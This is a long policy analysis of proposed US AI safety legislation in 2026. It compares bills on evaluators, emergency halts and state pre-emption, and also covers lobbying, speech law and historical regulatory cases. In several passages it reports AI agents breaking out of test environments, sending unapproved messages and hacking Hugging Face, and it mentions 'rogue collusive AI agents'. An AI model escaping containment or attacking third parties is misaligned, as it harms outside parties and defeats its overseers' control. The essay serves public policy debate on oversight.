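Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security team linked it to the company's own agents on July 20, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement the next day.

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrict a risky model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A working off switch limits the damage once someone has noticed the problem, but OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after the main attack began.

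A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked that the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, include language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This was the most direct response to what had gone wrong. On August 26, OpenAI and METR published their reports. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger isolation for its tests, less internet access and more monitoring of its agents' reasoning.

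In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. They had not published the bill's text when the talks became public.

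A court can apply a duty of care to how a company designs and handles a model at any stage, which is an advantage over a duty tied to release. But the company may not learn exactly what the duty required until something has gone wrong.

On September 29, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days' access to new models. President Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

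Law enforcement moved faster than legislation. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can examine how OpenAI ran its tests, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

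### What was already under way

Several of the proposals predate the break-in. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a testing bill in the Senate on September 29, 2025. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme offering standardised and classified tests of advanced systems. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. Biometric Update reports that the two senators defended the bill's attention to extreme scenarios, while the White House warned that heavy regulation would help China.

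The incident gave Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal a better chance of a hearing but did not change its content. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026. Senator Mark Warner's AI bill, S.5061, dates from July and so also predates the autumn's alarm.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that Subramanyam wanted to amend, was a section of an older draft, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Roll Call (2026) described as long expected. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, explains that they drew the new bill from it. The printed text of the House of Representatives'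 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated July 22, less than a day after the admission, which is too soon for anyone to have drafted its licensing scheme for evaluators in response.

The summer's incidents had more influence on the bills that appeared in November and December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote about researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also cite the incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and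 hack other companies.

The incident seems to have done more to make stronger measures respectable than to put the subject on the agenda. In June, before the intrusion, the leading House proposal was an audit and disclosure law. By December, members of Congress were proposing government standards and approval before release.

### Four proposals compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the most useful comparison of the current bills. It finds that FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The table adds a draft that Anthropic circulated in October. It gives the July text of FRONTIER except where it mentions November.

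| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | Periodically | Continuously, at the largest developers | Before approval for release | Before internal use and before release |
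| Standard | No imminent risk of a listed disaster | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Set through a new Commerce regulator | Government safety standards |
| What can stop a release | Government order, for imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Temporary order by the Commerce Secretary, at a similar threshold | Lack of approval | Commerce Secretary's decision |
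| State laws | Displaces some | July: displaces frontier safety rules. November: keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |

### How FRONTIER would work

The July version of FRONTIER has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. A developer enters the first tier by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. The developer must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model.

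The second tier covers companies that have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. California's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue over $500 million, so a heavily funded start-up with few customers could be exempt from them but still be covered by FRONTIER.

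The third tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending. Each must retain an independent verification organisation, which continuously assesses whether the company's safeguards are adequate and can see its unredacted records at any time.

The bill has a clever answer to the problem of weak evaluators. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan naming the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the regulator must find the plan adequate. This would deal with much of Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's unstated thresholds. Evaluators would also have a strong reason to be strict, because the regulator must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

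However, the developer still picks its evaluator, and METR's admission shows that even an unpaid investigator can feel pressure from the prospect of a future working relationship. FRONTIER requires applicants to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and has Congress's audit office report on that independence every year. Having the regulator assign evaluators to companies would be a simpler protection.

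The July text defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. One natural way to apply this is to require that

B > p × L

where B is the benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $30 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if p is below 3%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 1% would accept it, and one who says 5% would reject it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to such harms at all. The test also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful, so a developer could pass by making its model more valuable and no safer.

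Two details in the bill need fixing. The regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers are learning to get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous future model could fall below the threshold, and the regulator would have no way to apply the bill to it. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or publication of the weights. Retraining that changes a model's behaviour, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did, might not count. The regulator has 180 days to write more detailed criteria and could close this second gap.

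FRONTIER's rules on incidents are better than the California law's. They require reporting of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under FRONTIER, assuming its research model was above the threshold.

### The power to halt a model

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency power in the July bill. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order,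 and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules.

This procedure would supply most of what was missing in June, when Commerce cut off Claude Fable 5 with a letter. It would also set a much higher threshold: a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Amazon's report on Fable would hardly have met that test. The July bill also makes this section the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on such grounds, so officials could no longer use an export letter instead.

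Anthropic's draft goes further in the same direction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets the threshold in the table and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without human oversight.

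The two proposals also differ on when an evaluator must alert the government. FRONTIER requires an alert within 72 hours of the evaluator determining that a risk is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who found the danger on the first day of a 30-day assessment could wait more than a month to report it, although a responsible one would not.

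Anthropic replied that the draft represents policies it had advocated since June. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He is right that it is much weaker. Whether it would make stopping a model harder depends on how much power the government has now, and its use of export law in June was legally doubtful. A narrow power that survives in court could be more useful than a broad one that doesn't. But a law that lets officials act only when disaster is imminent requires them to judge imminence from the kind of evidence that testers find hardest to produce. It also does little about a model that is merely untested.

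### Licences and government standards

MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would let developers read the rules before submitting a model.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) comes from Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

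Of the bills under consideration, this one fits the July incident best. Evaluators inside OpenAI in late May could have seen the unapproved messages and told the government, whether or not the company recognised what the messages meant. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be such a third party, and if the final text makes liability strict, it would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

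SAFE AI also goes well beyond testing. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would let the government's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. These powers make the bill the strongest of these bills and probably the hardest to pass, because an ordinary testing requirement could win support from members of Congress who would not vote to control the pace of an industry.

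Someone must also write such standards, but the federal testing centre lacked the decades of accident records that aircraft regulators had, and it did not even have a permanent director. The SAFE AI sponsors allow time to write the standards, but that creates a different problem.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1, 2028, and wants to release it at once.

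One pending bill would give government testers 21 days with a model before release. If the testers had no power to refuse release, a developer that handed over its model on March 1 could release it on March 22, whatever the testers had found and even if they had not finished. The Institute for Security and Technology has criticised reviews that have a deadline and no power to block, because they are only as strong as the agency's capacity.

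The arithmetic supports the institute. If a thorough review occupies the agency's whole staff for 21 days, the agency can complete only one in that time. If three developers submit models on the same day, each model gets a third of a thorough review, and all three go on sale on March 22. METR used $400,000 in credits on a single investigation. The federal centre's annual budget of $10 million would pay for 25 such investigations if it spent nothing on salaries.

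Even so, a short review has some value. The testers might find a flaw that the developer is glad to fix, and a company that ignored a written warning would look very bad in court if the predicted harm then occurred.

Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until it is approved. If the same three developers joined a queue and each review took 21 days, the last would wait 63 days, until May 3. The independent organisations could shorten the queue by hiring more staff or running reviews in parallel, but the regulator would still need enough staff to judge their reports. A staff shortage would therefore delay developers, whereas under the first law it would deprive the public of a proper test. Developers would probably lobby for a larger agency budget, as drug makers have done for the FDA.

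Under a fully working SAFE AI Act, evaluators would have started testing the model inside the company before the staff began using it. The developer could perhaps release it on March 1 itself if it met the standards, but the Secretary could block the release if it failed.

But most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, they would begin on September 1, 2028, six months after this release. Until then the government could only issue emergency orders, a power that would take effect almost immediately. FRONTIER's July text is somewhat faster, with regulations due in 180 days and the main duties starting after a year.

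Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait SAFE AI's biggest problem. Evaluators and standards take time to establish, but duties that need neither could start sooner. Within weeks of a bill's passage, Congress could require developers to report incidents, contain their tests and give existing government testers access.

### What happens to the state laws

The sponsors have changed their position on pre-emption more than on anything else. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, which drew Trahan a lot of criticism. The July bill barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and its summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Senate draft under discussion in September would also have overridden state laws.

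On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline that preserves state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MONITOR and SAFE AI also preserve such laws, an approach known as a federal floor.

The technology industry's case for a single rulebook rests partly on an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a federal bill that covers a handful of frontier developers, since displacing three quite similar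 frontier laws would save far less.

A federal floor leaves companies exposed to further state rules. Developers wanted a federal law because it would settle which rules they had to follow, so the industry has little reason to support a bill that adds federal duties while keeping state ones.

### Votes and committees in the next Congress

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start again in committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus that month and a president still opposed to regulation.

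Democrats will have a majority in the House, so their leaders will decide which bills get a vote. The main committee there is Energy and Commerce, where Trahan and Obernolte both currently sit. FRONTIER is the bill most likely to clear the committee, because it has the fewest requirements and has been through the most drafting. Obernolte has not joined the revised version, but Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. House Democrats could pass either bill without Republican votes if they stayed united.

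Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so neither party can pass one alone. The Commerce Committee oversees the department that would house the new regulator. Cruz, the committee's current chair, cancelled a meeting to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, released principles in October that rely on the federal government for testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write of Democrats retaking Congress as a whole in January. A Democratic majority in the Senate would put Cantwell in line to chair the committee, though she would still need Republican votes on the floor.

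President Trump could veto any bill Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In March, his administration asked Congress for a national standard that would preempt state laws. Trahan's change of position in November therefore made FRONTIER easier for Democrats to support but harder to use in negotiations with the White House and Senate Republicans.

Congress could still reach a compromise by displacing state rules only on the few subjects that a strong federal law covers, such as audits and incident reports. Democrats would be unlikely to accept that without government testing and a usable power to block a release, and Klobuchar has made government testing a condition of any agreement. Supporters may also try to attach a narrow testing requirement to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Republican leaders tried to do the same with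 pre-emption in 2025.

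## Why requirements have come slowly: the cases compared

The table compares thirteen attempts at regulation. Unless otherwise noted, the last column shows the time from the event that prompted action to the day a binding rule passed.

| Case | Trigger | Proposal ready? | Agency with authority? | Measurable standard? | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | Yes, but without tests before sale | Yes, limited | No | Safety filing; sale unless officials object | 8 months |
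| US drugs, 1962 | Thalidomide report, July 1962 | Yes | Yes | A method: controlled trials | Approval and proof of effect | 3 months |
| US cars, 1966 | General Motors scandal, March 1966 | Yes | No | No | Self-certification | 6 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2020 | First crash, October 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Tighter control of delegated checks | 26 months |
| China, 2023 | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Yes, the 2022 algorithm rules | Yes | Not until 2024 | Assessment and filing | 7 months |
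| India, 2024 | Gemini's answer about Modi, February 2024 | No | Doubtful | No | Permission rule, withdrawn in two weeks | No lasting rule |
| EU, general-purpose models | ChatGPT's launch | Yes, but without duties on such models | No | No | Tests and a report, no approval | 20 months to the law, 32 to the duties |
| EU, intimate-image tools | Grok, December 2025 | Yes, a bill on other matters | Yes | No | Ban that in effect requires testing | 11 months until it applied |
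| California, companion chatbots | Garcia suit, October 2024 | No | No; users can sue | No | Crisis protocol | 12 months |
| California, frontier models | No incident; veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Yes | Attorney general only | No | Published framework and results | 12 months |
| US executive branch, 2026 | Mythos warning, April 2026 | No | Disputed | Secret | Voluntary review | 2 months; no statute |
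| White House accord, 2026 | Agent break-ins, July 2026 | No | No | No | Pledges | 10 weeks; nothing binding |
| Congress, 2026 | Agent break-ins, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Nothing by early December | Over 4 months so far |

Legislators rarely waited for a measurable standard before acting. American officials wrote the first car safety standards after the 1966 Act, China published its pass marks six months after its rule took effect, and the EU's code of practice arrived almost a year after the AI Act. Having a bill already under consideration mattered much more than having a standard. Each of the three fastest American statutes began as such a bill, and in each case a scandal made the bill embarrassing to oppose.

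The 737 MAX is an exception to the pattern, because Congress took 26 months to pass a law even though the FAA had full authority and a numerical safety rule, and 346 people had died. Regulators had grounded the aircraft, so legislators could wait for the investigators. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on model makers are exceptions in the other direction. They passed without a disaster, and mostly required what the leading companies already did.

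Legislators have introduced many AI bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) records that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023 and enacted 14, about 7%.

How slow Congress seems depends on whether the count starts when a bill is introduced or when an incident occurs. Copeland's drug bill took five years to pass, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill is 14 months old. But Congress passed the drug bill eight months after the elixir deaths, and it has been less than five months since the Hugging Face break-in. It is too early to conclude that the break-in will produce no law.

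### Do incidents produce law?

The older cases are a biased sample, because people remember the disasters that led to laws. A fair test also has to count the disasters that led to none. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) does this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. Between 2007 and 2015, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score with its number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses, all relative to that country's long-term average.

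Neither the frequency nor the severity of disasters predicted better policy, and the weak relationship between them ran slightly the other way. Chile and Japan are both wealthy and were both hit unusually hard, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's barely moved. The scores are governments' ratings of themselves, averaged over 22 activities. An average can hide one important new law, so the study is better evidence about broad reform than about single statutes.

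American gun law shows that a shock can also push policy in the direction reformers don't want. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin examined 25 years of state legislation and found that legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. The shootings had a clear effect on enacted laws only in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, which loosened gun controls. An AI disaster could likewise lead Congress to pay for better cyber defences and leave testing voluntary.

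The effects of several events can accumulate, however. Congress changed aviation security unusually quickly after September 11, 2001, but earlier bombings and crashes had already brought all of the issues to its attention.

Nobody appears to have measured how often an AI incident leads to a law. The nearest study, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. The database's editors had tagged public responses to 48 of them. Incidents in which nobody could identify the system's developer or the person using it, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the cases with responses, and they drew the strongest demand for legislation. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, and parents, police and legislators all responded.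 In 2025, Congress passed a law against publishing such images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Incidents involving well-known companies often led to much less. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Microsoft responded with a blog post. Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis in 2024, and Google issued a statement. Neither incident resulted in a testing requirement. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Congress still didn't require such cars to pass a federal safety test before using public roads.

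Requirements may have come slowly partly because companies can act before legislatures do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares reported risk from self-driving cars in the six months before and after 17 events, such as crashes and new federal policies. It notes that Uber suspended testing within nine days of the Arizona death, and argues that identifiable companies respond to regulatory and reputational pressure while anonymous users of deepfake tools don't. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found some kind of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 AI incidents, usually after harm and outside pressure. The percentage is rough because it comes from automated keyword searches of news reports.

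OpenAI's flattery update fits this explanation, because the company withdrew it within days and the danger passed before any legislature could vote. Grok may have led to a law partly because X's announced fix visibly failed.

### Standards, testers and imported models

The lack of an agreed test better explains why laws are weak than why they are late. California's legislators could not say what score a model should reach, so they required companies to publish their own thresholds and results. The lack of agreement did cause delay in Europe, where unfinished technical standards were one official reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

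Legislators can also reasonably ask who would carry out government reviews. In three months of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent three-quarters as much on federal lobbying as the American testing centre receives in a year. But testers are scarce partly because no law requires the reviews. Legislatures are unlikely to fund hundreds of reviewers for a review that companies can decline. In 1966, Congress created the car safety agency and its duties together.

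One country's law can achieve less when models come from abroad or anyone can download them. When Anthropic checked Amazon's report on Fable 5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. British ministers cite the country's dependence on American and Chinese models as a reason not to act alone. A law can cover foreign companies that sell access to their models domestically, as the EU's does, but it can do little about copies people have already downloaded.

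This is a good argument against a long review of a model when an equally capable one is already free to download. It is weaker as an argument for leaving the most capable closed models unreviewed, because downloadable models tend to trail them by some months, and defenders can use that time to fix flaws found using the new model.

### The race between developers

Kaplan said Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop because competitors would not stop, and the White House warned that strict rules would help China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a game-theory model to explain why even a disaster might not change this. In simplified form, suppose the first developer to deploy wins a prize W and the loser gets nothing. Either one's deployment carries a probability p of a disaster that costs everyone D and destroys the prize. A developer then expects:

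Going first: (1 − p) × W − p × D

Letting the rival go first: −p × D

The difference between them is (1 − p) × W. D cancels out, so a smaller accident that convinces everyone the real disaster would be terrible gives neither developer a reason to wait. If each thinks its rival is more dangerous, a larger D is even a reason to hurry. A law changes the result if it makes the company that causes the disaster pay a penalty F. This subtracts p × F from the first line only, so a large enough F makes waiting the better choice.

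The model assumes that somebody will certainly deploy and that the winner takes nearly everything. Real companies have shown a little more restraint than that. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026. But these pauses were short, and a company can pause briefly without giving up the race.

The fear of falling behind China has less support, since China's own required assessment did not keep its developers from becoming America's main competitors. This fear probably explains legislators' caution better than it predicts a testing law's effects.

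### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The older technology companies spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic, but some have barely increased their budgets. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent the most of the older companies, $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million,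 according to *Financial Times* figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Election spending was larger. Political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Of the two rival networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit affiliated with Public First, on condition that it not use the money for elections.

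Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

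These totals are poor evidence that spending caused the delay. Some of the money came from supporters of regulation, including Anthropic, which backed SB 53. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost in South Carolina's Senate race. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. And the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously.

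Opponents of strict rules did better in quieter negotiations over wording. The White House shortened its proposed review after the industry objected, and legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 and the release ban from the RAISE Act late in the process.

Research on Congress helps explain why requirements have come slowly. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart* describes a study by Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Haishan Yuan of more than 1,500 bills between 2005 and 2017. They compared House members' votes just before and after natural disasters with the positions of groups that had funded the members' campaigns. Members sided with these donors more often just after a disaster, when politics got less news coverage and the public was paying less attention to it.

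### Is a licence for a model a restraint on speech?

American courts usually strike down prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid expression in advance. A developer refused a licence to release a model could argue that the refusal was a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher first ask whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence for his encryption program. The courts agreed that source code, which programmers read and discuss, can be protected speech. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are closer to object code, though training algorithms and the text people write with a model probably are protected.

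If the First Amendment does apply, how strictly a court reviews a testing requirement depends largely on what the tests measure. A test of whether a model seeks power or deceives its operators concerns the model's conduct, not its opinions, so a court could treat a rule requiring such a test as "content-neutral". The government would then have to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important interests.

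A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to call content-neutral, because the result depends on what the text is about. A content-based rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules meet that standard. But in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training designated terrorist groups, even in law and conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

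Critics can reply that almost all a language model does is produce text, and that training it to pass one test changes what it writes on other subjects. For example, safety training can worsen a model's political bias. China's standard is the extreme case because it includes political questions. An American test limited to hacking, weapons and loss of control would be much easier to defend.

If a court did treat a licence as content-based, the law would also need clear criteria, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. FRONTIER's emergency orders come close to meeting these requirements because they include written reasons and quick hearings. A copy of the 1962 drug law would probably fail, because under that law the maker bears the burden of proof and an unanswered application keeps the product off the market.

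Speech law has caused little of the delay so far, and Newsom did not rely on it when he vetoed SB 1047. The major questions doctrine has probably mattered more. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic and political importance. A president who wanted compulsory testing therefore could not order an existing agency to begin it without legal risk, and would have to get the proposal through Congress.

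### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Companies that try to slow down together face a different legal risk, under antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

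The subscribers will have trouble proving an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to start such a case. Antitrust law also generally lets companies lobby together for a law. A private pact to pause would be much riskier. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defence that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts might also reject a safety defence from AI companies that agreed to delay their models.

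A statute would solve most of this problem, since a company is not making a deal with its rivals when it waits because the law requires it. The suit came too late to explain the earlier years of delay, but it gives careful companies another reason to prefer a legal requirement to a pledge.

### Why majorities have not been enough

Most Americans say they want AI safety rules. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. According to Stan, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, though those votes may have had more to do with electricity bills than with safety tests.

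Support for a bill depends heavily on how a pollster describes it. In 2024 a poll for one of SB 1047's sponsors found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% support for the same bill after telling people that it would create a new state agency and could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines. A legislator who opposes a testing bill can therefore find a poll to justify that position. Gallup's respondents were also split on who should make the rules, with only about half wanting the government to write them and about as many wanting companies to write them jointly.

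Few people choose a candidate on this issue. A House member who ignores an 80% majority loses little if most of that majority votes on prices or immigration, but a company will remember one vote on a testing bill for years. Even in the Bores race, where AI money dominated, both leading candidates favoured safety rules, so voters could not use the election to reject them. Ballot measures let people vote on a single subject, but the United States has no national ones.

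### The case for waiting

The delay may have been wise. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) argues that flexible rules have often helped new industries, while hasty ones have done harm. It cites the early internet, when American policymakers let private companies lead. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan cautioned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes this warning and disputes it.

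Rules written early may require the wrong tests. A list of required tests written in 2023 would probably have missed both ChatGPT's flattery and the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Rules can also protect large firms. A $5 million assessment would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Europe's privacy law seems to have had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect in 2018, and that the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated. Rules may also keep some useful products from ever appearing, as Peltzman estimated for drugs.

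A government learns very little by waiting unless someone has to keep records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recalls that tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data when early policy could have made a difference. It argues for transparency before harm is obvious, though it does not accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

The incident data support this concern. In Mumtaz and colleagues' sample, organisations found only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. The database depends on news reports, so it misses many problems that companies caught quietly, but legislators can't learn from those either. And if legislators wait for proof of an irreversible harm, they can act only after it has happened.

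This reply justifies requiring companies to test their models, keep the results and report incidents, with an exemption for small companies. It is a much weaker argument for a fixed pass mark, and the case for waiting to set one is still fairly strong.

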